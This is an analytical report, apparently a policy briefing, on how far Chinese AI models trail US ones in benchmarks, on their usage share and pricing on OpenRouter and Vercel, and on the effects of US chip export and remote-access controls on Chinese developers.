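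On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real problems from well-known public code, GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by only six points. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and has not published, it trails by 36. The two tests set different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But developers cannot train a model on PortBench's problems or tune it to the test, so the larger gap there suggests that public coding scores overstate the Chinese models' ability. V4 Pro also trailed GPT-5.5 by a wide margin on ARC-AGI-2, a restricted set of abstract puzzles, scoring 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%.

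CAISI found the same pattern when it tested an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. The model scored slightly above GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93.1% to 91.8%) but far below it on a set of hacking challenges (40.0% to 73.5%).

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with US models in general capability more than any other Chinese model of 2026, but it remained weak in cyber security. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, tested the model on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker wants on the target machine, while the strongest US models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

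The same evaluators tested models on a long agent task, attacking a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a way in, so success does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

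Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model would need to succeed at 98.9% of them to finish the task in seven of ten attempts. A model that succeeded at 93.1% would finish in only one of ten. Real steps vary in difficulty, but this helps explain why two models can perform similarly on short questions and very differently on tasks that take hours.

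The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as another possible explanation for the gap in cyber security. A model trained partly on another model's answers would learn less in areas where that other model refuses to help, and US developers filter dangerous cyber requests. Nobody has shown that this happened with Kimi K3.

When the gap is measured in months, though, cyber security is not always the weakest area. CAISI placed GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months compared with six for the model overall. The best US models had improved so fast at cyber tasks that a few months made a very large difference to the scores. The scores are therefore more useful for judging what an attacker could do today, while the lag in months helps to estimate when Chinese models will have a given skill.

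Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, recently added a measure of hallucination to its index, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### What makes the lag look shorter or longer than it is

Selective reporting can shorten a Chinese model's apparent lag by about six months, as it did for V4 Pro, although US companies also choose which results to publish. Public tests have another weakness, because their questions can end up in the training data. Epoch's index, which is built largely from many public benchmarks, spreads this risk but does not remove it.

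Unreleased US models also make the measured lag too short, because Epoch and CAISI can date the frontier only by models they can test. If a US laboratory holds back a finished model for safety reasons, the public frontier does not advance and Chinese developers appear to catch up. Liang Wenfeng's leaked estimate of a 12-to-18-month lag is longer than any of these test results suggest, possibly because he was allowing for unreleased models.

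Other choices make Chinese models look worse. CAISI runs every model with the same simple agent software and a fixed limit on text, which is fair in one sense but may not suit a model tuned for different tools. Small changes in the set-up can affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Zhipu when it tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later.

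For the capability tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the evaluators switched off the filters that US companies place around their models. This is the right way to compare capabilities, but most customers use the filtered versions, so the practical gap between the two countries' models is smaller than the gap in scores on hacking tasks that the US filters would block.

Comparing each country's best model also ignores cost. CAISI considered only one US model, GPT-5.4 mini, comparable to V4 Pro in both price and performance. It scored 749 to V4 Pro's 800, so a customer with a fixed budget might see no lag. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, and a new model can take weeks to appear in an index. Epoch's 1 September scores predate the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash later that month.

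### From R1 to Kimi K3.1

No Chinese model since DeepSeek's R1 has had a shorter lag in time on Epoch's scores. In January 2025, R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by three points and about five weeks. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 came slightly closer in points that July, 2.7 behind the best US model, but a US model had scored at least as high more than three months earlier. OpenAI and Google then released stronger models faster than Chinese companies could match them, and by January 2026 the gap was almost seven points. It reached about eight points with Qwen3.7-Max in May, before Kimi K3 cut it to five in July. DeepSeek's V4 Pro gained six points between its April and August versions, less than four months apart, which is faster than the US frontier usually advances.

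CAISI's estimates also show the lag shrinking, though over a shorter period, from eight months for V4 Pro in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June. Both estimates come from fitted scores with margins of error, so the lag could have shrunk by more or less than two months.

People who argue that the gap is closing usually cite percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a 3% gap on the LiveBench benchmark, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports the scores he compared, 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model.

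The fall from 15% to 3% is good evidence that Chinese models improved on the kind of puzzles and questions LiveBench uses. It is much weaker evidence about the lag in months, because a small difference near the top of a test can take a long time to close. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, so the 3% gap also depended on one unusually strong release. V4 Pro had also looked almost level with US models on some public tests, but CAISI's other tests put it eight months behind.

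By late November, commentators were saying that the gap between US and Chinese models was widening. Tom's Hardware reported that the leading US model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but US competition was growing in smaller models that people can run on their own machines. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American startup Thinking Machines, scored 20, the same as a Qwen model of a similar class that was several months old.

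An 18-point gap is large, but it is not evidence of 18 points of new American progress. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, and Chinese models did worse on the added tests. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Converting the gap into months would require retesting older models to find when a US model first scored 47 under the new method. Dividing the gap by Epoch's 14 points a year would not work, because the two indexes use different scales.

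Estimates of the gap in months rose less sharply. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch report that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites a September estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. The article forecasts that the gap could reach nine months if US companies make distillation harder. It also links the widening gap to tighter limits on renting foreign chips, which reportedly delayed new Zhipu models.

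Both readings are consistent with their timing, since Lea wrote soon after a strong DeepSeek release and the November comparison followed a strong Anthropic one. The evidence is better that the gap narrowed over the summer, because Epoch scored all the models on one scale. It plausibly widened in the autumn, since US companies released several stronger models then, but the size of the change is uncertain until someone tests Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 on the same version of an index.

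Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, points out that evaluations showed Chinese models trailing throughout the past year, while people in Washington continued to describe China as catching up or even winning. She thinks they conflate frontier capability with other advantages, such as China's electricity supply and the popularity of its open models. The test results support her view of the frontier, since no Chinese model has yet taken first place on Epoch's index. How large a lead the United States needs is a policy question that the tests cannot settle.

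## Usage and price data: where Chinese models win customers

In the last week of November 2026, Chinese models processed about two thirds of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch to an American model at any time. Most traffic there now goes to models that are some months behind the best but cost far less.

### Shares on OpenRouter

Chinese models averaged 11% of usage on OpenRouter in 2025, according to CNBC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Their share passed 30% in early February 2026 and stayed above that level. At one point in mid-July, the five most-used models were all Chinese. Gordon reports that in one week that month, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that US companies used on the platform. Chinese models took the top five places again in the week of 5–11 October, according to Global Times' *Led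 by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* reports total usage of 252 trillion tokens for 23–29 November, and attributes 166 trillion to Chinese models and 14 trillion to American ones. etnet presents this as a Chinese lead of 11.9 to one, but that ratio is misleading because the national totals include only the nine most-used models. The other 72 trillion tokens went to lower-ranked models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra just missed the top nine with 4.33 trillion, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, and including it would raise the American total by 31%. Even if all 72 trillion had gone to American models, Chinese models would still lead by almost two to one.

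Chinese models' lead is much smaller in requests than in tokens. They received about 48% of requests on OpenRouter in the week of 5–11 October, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Chinese models led by more than four to one in Global Times' token totals for the same week. The list causes part of the difference, but agents probably contribute too, since one long task can use as many tokens as a large number of short questions.

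### Tokens and money on Vercel

Vercel, an American company that helps developers build and run web applications, operates a similar service called AI Gateway and publishes data on spending as well as tokens. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu as "open-weight" developers. All four are Chinese, so the open-weight share it reports is a share for Chinese developers that excludes Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi.

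The table combines that index with three other sources. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers June, while TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* cover later months. heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) also puts the latest open-weight share above 70%.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending | Source |
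|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | over 60% | Vercel |
| June | 29% | under 4% | 61% | Vercel |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% | Vercel |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% | TechCentral.ie |
| September | 71% | about 23% | – | Banyan Hill |

In September, closed models accounted for 77% of spending but only 29% of tokens, and open models made up the rest. An average token from a closed model therefore cost about eight times as much as one from an open model. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so the spending shares don't reflect private discounts.

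Coding shows the same split between usage and spending. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the coding tokens on the gateway, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the coding spending. Video was an exception, as Chinese developers received about 70% of spending.

Anthropic's share of spending has fallen since then. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* describes Vercel's November report, which puts Anthropic at about 32% of spending, half its share in December 2025. OpenAI had risen from about 9% to nearly 15%, and other developers, American and Chinese, received more than half. Most spending on Vercel no longer goes to Anthropic, as it once did. Vercel sometimes revises its methods, which may explain some of the fall.

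### Whose traffic this is

*State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenRouter served more than 5 million developers at the end of 2025. YipitData, which sells market data, describes them as probably price-sensitive and quick to switch to whatever gives the most tokens per dollar. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the platform's figures exclude usage through AI companies' own APIs, the big cloud services, private installations and consumer apps. OpenAI did not rank first on OpenRouter in any month of the year analysed in JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, presumably because most of its customers buy from it directly.

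OpenRouter is also small compared with China's total usage. China's data regulator said in March that the country was processing 140 trillion tokens a day, according to Gordon. OpenRouter averaged 36 trillion a day worldwide in its record week in November.

Giveaways distort the figures a little. In February, according to Dataconomy, developer tools such as Cline raised MiniMax M2.5's token count by letting people use the model for free. But JDN calculated that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic, so giveaways cannot explain the Chinese lead.

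Vercel's customers are closer to ordinary businesses, but a minority of them may account for most of the open-weight traffic. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, when those models handled 29% of tokens.

Download figures are older and harder to interpret. They don't show how much a model is used, and automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* reports over a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models by January 2026. It also reports that Chinese models account for 17.1% of developers' downloads and American models for 15.8%, a far narrower lead than Chinese models have on OpenRouter.

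### What corporate users say they save

Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in June that the cryptocurrency company had nearly halved its AI spending by steering employees towards cheaper models, including Kimi and GLM, according to Asianet Newsable. Flo Crivello, who runs the startup Lindy, said the company saved millions by moving all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek. Neither company has published accounts of the savings, and Coinbase's figure covers its whole effort to use cheaper models.

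Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service but has not said how much it saves. DoorDash uses Kimi for "lower-level work" in coding. The coding company Cursor built its own model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 and admitted this only after users had noticed. These companies use Chinese models for particular jobs, and only Lindy describes a complete switch.

### A monthly bill

DeepSeek's API cost as little as $0.15 per million input tokens in October 2026, according to Dong-A Ilbo. OpenAI charged $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charged $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. At those prices, a customer using a billion input tokens a month would pay DeepSeek $150, OpenAI $2,000 or Anthropic $4,000 for them.

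Output usually costs more than input, and a weaker model can lose some of its price advantage there. Suppose a company runs 10,000 coding tasks a month and each needs 10,000 output tokens, for a total of 100 million. The table uses the output prices that Gordon reported in July, leaves out input costs, and assumes that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeds at the first attempt.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Same number of tokens | Twice the tokens | Twice the tokens and two attempts per task |
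|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $50 | $5,000 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $1,500 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $440 | $880 | $1,760 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | $87 | $174 | $348 |

Kimi K3 is cheaper than Fable 5 only if it uses fewer than 3.3 times as many tokens in total. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, at its earlier prices, the limit was 57 times, and it is implausible that the model would need that many more tokens. DeepSeek has since raised its flagship prices, significantly according to Global Times, but they were low enough that it could raise them a lot and still undercut Fable 5.

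Labour costs can affect which model is cheaper more than token costs do. At two attempts per task, 10,000 attempts fail each month. If an engineer paid $60 an hour needs one minute to spot each failure, that adds $10,000, twice Fable 5's entire bill. Chinese models are therefore cheapest for work that software can check, or where an occasional mistake does little harm.

Customers can also pay far less than list prices, because agents resend much of the same text at every step and providers charge less for text they have already processed and stored. According to DonanımHaber, OpenRouter customers paid an average of less than one cent per million input tokens for DeepSeek's leading model.

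### Why give the weights away?

Open weights help a little-known company find customers. A developer in another country can try the model without signing a contract, then adapt it or run it where the developer's data must stay. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models through approved American providers, which is possible only because the weights are public. Zhipu makes a similar offer to governments that want to control their own AI. It released GLM-5.2 days after US officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's best models, and used the cutoff in its marketing.

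Outside developers also improve the models. BestHub counts more than 200,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cursor's work on Moonshot's Kimi showed other companies that Kimi could support a commercial coding product. Alibaba and Moonshot did not have to pay for this work, but they have no automatic right to the results.

The main drawback of open weights is that anyone can sell the same model. More than 40 providers offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter. They pay for chips and electricity but not for the research, so they can undercut DeepSeek and still make money. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* found that use of the earlier R1 and V3 models on other companies' servers grew nearly twentyfold in the months after R1's release, while traffic to DeepSeek's own website fell. The huge share of tokens that DeepSeek's models process is therefore a poor guide to the company's income.

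That gives Alibaba and Zhipu a reason to withhold the weights of some new models. More than half of language-model requests on Vercel go to models less than two months old, according to Clubic, so a developer that withholds the weights for even a few weeks is the only seller for much of a model's commercial life. But customers who chose the company for its open weights may go to DeepSeek instead.

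### The price war and the "death zone"

Bloomberg describes a widely shared chart from Artificial Analysis that plots what some people call the "DeepSeek death zone", where developers will supposedly struggle to survive because DeepSeek's models are both better and cheaper than theirs. Chinese companies have good reason to worry, since one version of V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion tokens in a week in late November, more than the other eight leading models combined.

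DeepSeek is probably a greater threat to Chinese rivals than to American ones. Lisk (2026), a student at New York University, analysed 27 weeks of OpenRouter data and estimated that price changes have about 15 times as strong an effect on switching between two open models, or between two closed ones, as on switching between an open model and a closed one. If so, a cheaper DeepSeek model would take customers mainly from other developers of open models, such as MiniMax and Zhipu.

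Some Chinese developers still win customers despite DeepSeek's low prices. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 won substantial traffic on Vercel in July at more than 11 times DeepSeek's price per token, because customers wanted them for long agent tasks. Tencent's much cheaper Hy4 flash grew 47% in the same week that DeepSeek set its record. Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu all raised some prices in the spring, which would have been hard if customers cared only about price. A developer with a clearly better model or a rich parent company can withstand DeepSeek's prices, but a startup with an average model and no other business probably can't do so for long.

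American companies have joined the price war in cheaper models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, according to Tunguz's *There’s not enough AI*. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold during the discounts, and that most of the traffic OpenAI gained came from other developers. Anthropic's most expensive model, meanwhile, stayed at $50 per million output tokens.

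Price cuts may barely change the industry's total revenue. Demirer estimates a short-run price elasticity just above one, which means that a 10% cut increases use by slightly more than 10% and leaves spending almost unchanged. A company can still profit by taking customers from its competitors, until those competitors cut their prices too.

### Revenue and restrictions

OpenAI and Anthropic still earn many times as much as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Yicai Global concludes that foreign models remain highly competitive for the tasks customers pay most for, and that Chinese developers find it hard to earn money from their traffic. Open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel is rising, which suggests this is changing, but it is only about a third as large as their share of tokens.

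Some customers cannot use Chinese services, however low the price. In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices, and Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing that May that the company did not let employees use DeepSeek's app, although Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers. This distinction makes sense if the concern is data, because the app sends conversations to servers in China, while a copy of R1 on Microsoft's servers need not.

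Congress now seems concerned about more than where the data goes. It is investigating Airbnb's and Cursor's use of Chinese models, even though Airbnb says it runs them through American providers. Lawmakers also worry that Chinese developers could keep undercutting American ones, which hosting the models on American servers would not prevent. A ban on the models would be hard to enforce against companies that already have the weights, but the threat of a ban could discourage large firms from using them, since they have more to lose than startups from a dispute with Washington.

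## Export controls and the supply of chips

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could usually still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for large rentals of this kind.

The controls resemble a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some companies and not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. Before November they were a poor one, because they applied to every Chinese developer at once, which left no unaffected group in China, and because developers kept getting chips. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in mid-2025 that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April. Most estimates for 2026 put Chinese models four to nine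 months behind. That lag could mean either that the controls had little effect because enough chips got through, or that they hurt developers but good engineering made up for much of the damage.

The new rule's effect will be easier to identify because some developers depend on foreign data centres much more than others. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told the US broadcaster VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on them heavily, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down in 2027 and the others don't, the rule will be the likely cause. American companies have also been making distillation harder, however, which complicates the comparison.

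### From sales to rentals

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its first controls, in October 2022, and a tighter set in October 2023 limited China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H800, which DeepSeek used, and later the H20. In December 2024, BIS added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

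The United States then both tightened and loosened its controls. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules. In July 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case, according to *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

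The next change stopped Chinese companies from using foreign subsidiaries to get advanced chips without a licence. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes guidance of 31 May which made clear that these subsidiaries also need licences. Chinese companies could still rent computing power in data centres owned by others. This practice was well established by January 2025, when Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024 was about the same.

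### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule treats Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

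A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide Chinese customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator must also get permission to start renting chips already in place to Chinese customers above that threshold.

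BIS anticipated several ways around the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that capacity at separate sites is added together if a network links them into a single pool. The limit also applies if a non-Chinese company rents the capacity to train models for a Chinese one. Suppliers must be able to show how a data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

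An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. ByteDance could probably use it to choose which videos to show people, but not to train Doubao, because the exception excludes systems that generate new content.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers file reports. The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. If the report is correct, the rule is already affecting supply there, including for customers with no connection to China.

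Operators that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. In guidance issued on 1 December, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and promised to review requests case by case, according to VOA. The rule could be strict or fairly mild, depending on how many licences BIS grants.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose all of the rule's restrictions. The bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. A court could narrow the rule, but operators that want more Nvidia chips have a strong reason to comply in the meantime.

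### What 750 chips can train

Reuters puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS calculates a chip's processing performance by multiplying its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 15,824 units, so the 12 million threshold is equivalent to about 758 chips. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast, so about 330 of them reach the limit.

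Chips rarely run at their maximum speed in training. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, then 750 of them running for 90 days perform

750 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. That training would take more than two years on 750 H100 chips, and a model needing ten times as much computing would take about 22 years on the same chips.

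Smaller or more efficient models need fewer chips. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. A cluster of 750 chips provides 18,000 chip-hours a day and could do the same work in about five months. V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, which the cluster could provide in less than seven hours, although developers now use far more chip time for that stage.

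A developer could thus stay below the threshold while training a model like the one that alarmed investors in January 2025, but not a 2026 flagship on a competitive schedule. It might also rent several unconnected clusters, each below the limit, to run experiments or serve customers, but pooling them for one large training run would make them "linked".

### The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Unnamed sources told Reuters that Zhipu has not released GLM-5.5, its next flagship, on schedule, and that Moonshot expects longer gaps between its major models if it loses its foreign chips. The Business Times carried the report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The table separates public facts from what the sources said or predicted.

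| Claim | Basis | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November | The company's release | Public fact |
| Zhipu had planned GLM-5.5 for November | Two unnamed people | Reported internal plan |
| Safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay | One unnamed person | Reported cause |
| The rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later | The same person | Forecast |
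| Moonshot's release interval could grow from six months to 12 or more | One unnamed person | Forecast, if Moonshot loses all overseas computing |
| Kimi K4 could slip to about mid-2027 | The same person | Forecast |
| Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia | The Information | Press report; Moonshot declined to comment |

The chip rule is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release. The rule took effect on 19 November, and existing suppliers have until February to obtain licences. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but Reuters' source attributed the delay so far to distillation safeguards and gave the rule as a reason for further delay. Ordinary technical problems also delay large models, and GLM-5.5 has around 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4.

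Moonshot's forecast is better evidence about the rule, because Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. Its last three major releases came in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so another six-month interval would put Kimi K4 in January 2027. The forecast that K4 will come in mid-2027 assumes the worst case, in which Moonshot loses all its computing power abroad, but the rule allows smaller rentals and BIS may license some larger ones.

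At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the abandoned $150 million Indonesian deal would have covered the rental of about 4,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a year, many times what the threshold allows. Moonshot has since been looking for capacity in Europe, according to another of Reuters' sources. The limit on serving Chinese customers applies there too, although European countries are not among the five that need licences for every shipment.

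### Efficient designs and open weights

Chinese developers have long had reason to save computing power. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token because, like Huawei's Pangu 5.5, it activates only a few of its "experts" at a time. Training computation grows with the number of active parameters, so each token takes about one eighteenth of the computation it would take if the model used all 671 billion.

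Zhipu claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Moonshot also credits changes in architecture for Kimi K3's performance. Both companies have an interest in presenting their progress as the result of good engineering, especially when American rivals accuse them of distillation. DeepSeek's claims are easier to check because it has published many of its methods.

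Efficient methods only partly make up for a shortage of chips. American developers can read the same papers and apply the same methods to much larger clusters. A developer with few chips can also test fewer ideas before committing to a long training run, and some critics argue that it has less computing power left for safety testing.

Serving customers also takes chips. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it publicly acknowledged complaints that the model was very slow. Mint observed that open weights partly solve this problem, since foreign companies with Nvidia chips can run a model that its developer cannot serve fast enough.

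### Huawei's chips and Meituan's model

DeepSeek tried and failed to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, according to the Financial Times' unnamed sources. eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* reports that Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help. When that didn't work, DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips and kept Huawei's for running it. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) also reports that officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's technology.

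Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 cluster contains 384 Ascend 910C chips and beats a 72-chip Nvidia system on some measures, according to a SemiAnalysis assessment in Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. Needing more than five times as many chips is a serious drawback when chips are scarce.

Huawei's next generation of chips will not close the gap with Nvidia. Tom's Hardware lists 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. It would take 18 to 25 of the Huawei chips to match one Rubin in raw speed, but only about five to match how fast it reads from memory. Memory speed matters a lot for running a model, because the chip has to read the active parameters again for each step of output. Training depends more on raw speed and on fast connections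 between chips. This helps explain why DeepSeek first used Huawei's chips for running models.

Memory capacity is another constraint. During training, chips must store each parameter and several related numbers, which together commonly take about 16 bytes. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters would then need 25.6 terabytes, the entire memory of 178 Ascend 950DTs, before processing any text. Using more chips provides more memory, but the chips then spend more time exchanging data.

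Long training runs are difficult because thousands of chips have to work together, and one failure can stop them all. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. In a cluster of 10,000, something will fail about every 4.4 hours. If half an hour of work is lost each time, the cluster loses 11% of its time. Doubling the failure rate raises the loss to 23%, even though each chip would still fail only once every two and a half years on average.

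Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese-made chips. If true, this is the best evidence so far that domestic hardware can support a very large training run. The parameter count implies that the system had a lot of memory, but we can't tell from it how many chips Meituan used, how often they failed or how much the run cost. Chinese chips could be good enough to complete such a run but still too slow or too scarce for a company to compete at the frontier.

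Other developers are preparing to follow. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA platform to Huawei's CANN, and Zhipu is also working with Huawei. One Reuters source said Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Another said the capacity available in China could not replace Moonshot's overseas supply.

Not all the chips that Huawei sells as Chinese were made in Chinese factories. The House Select Committee on China claims that Huawei used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain millions of Ascend processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside finished chips) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023 and 2024. If the committee is right, China can make fewer chips on its own than Huawei's recent output suggests.

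### The military allegations

The US government justifies the controls mainly on military grounds. According to the November rule, advanced models could help develop conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, and support cyber-espionage and disinformation. The allegations against Zhipu and DeepSeek are more specific than these claims about possible uses.

In January 2025, BIS put Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology, saying that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. The company has since listed in Hong Kong and continued to release strong models, so its prediction about its business has held up reasonably well. Chinese companies already needed licences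 for the most advanced chips, which may have limited the additional effect of the blacklisting. BIS did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge what Zhipu had done for the military.

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said that procurement records of the armed forces and defence companies mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, and that the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. Nvidia said that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

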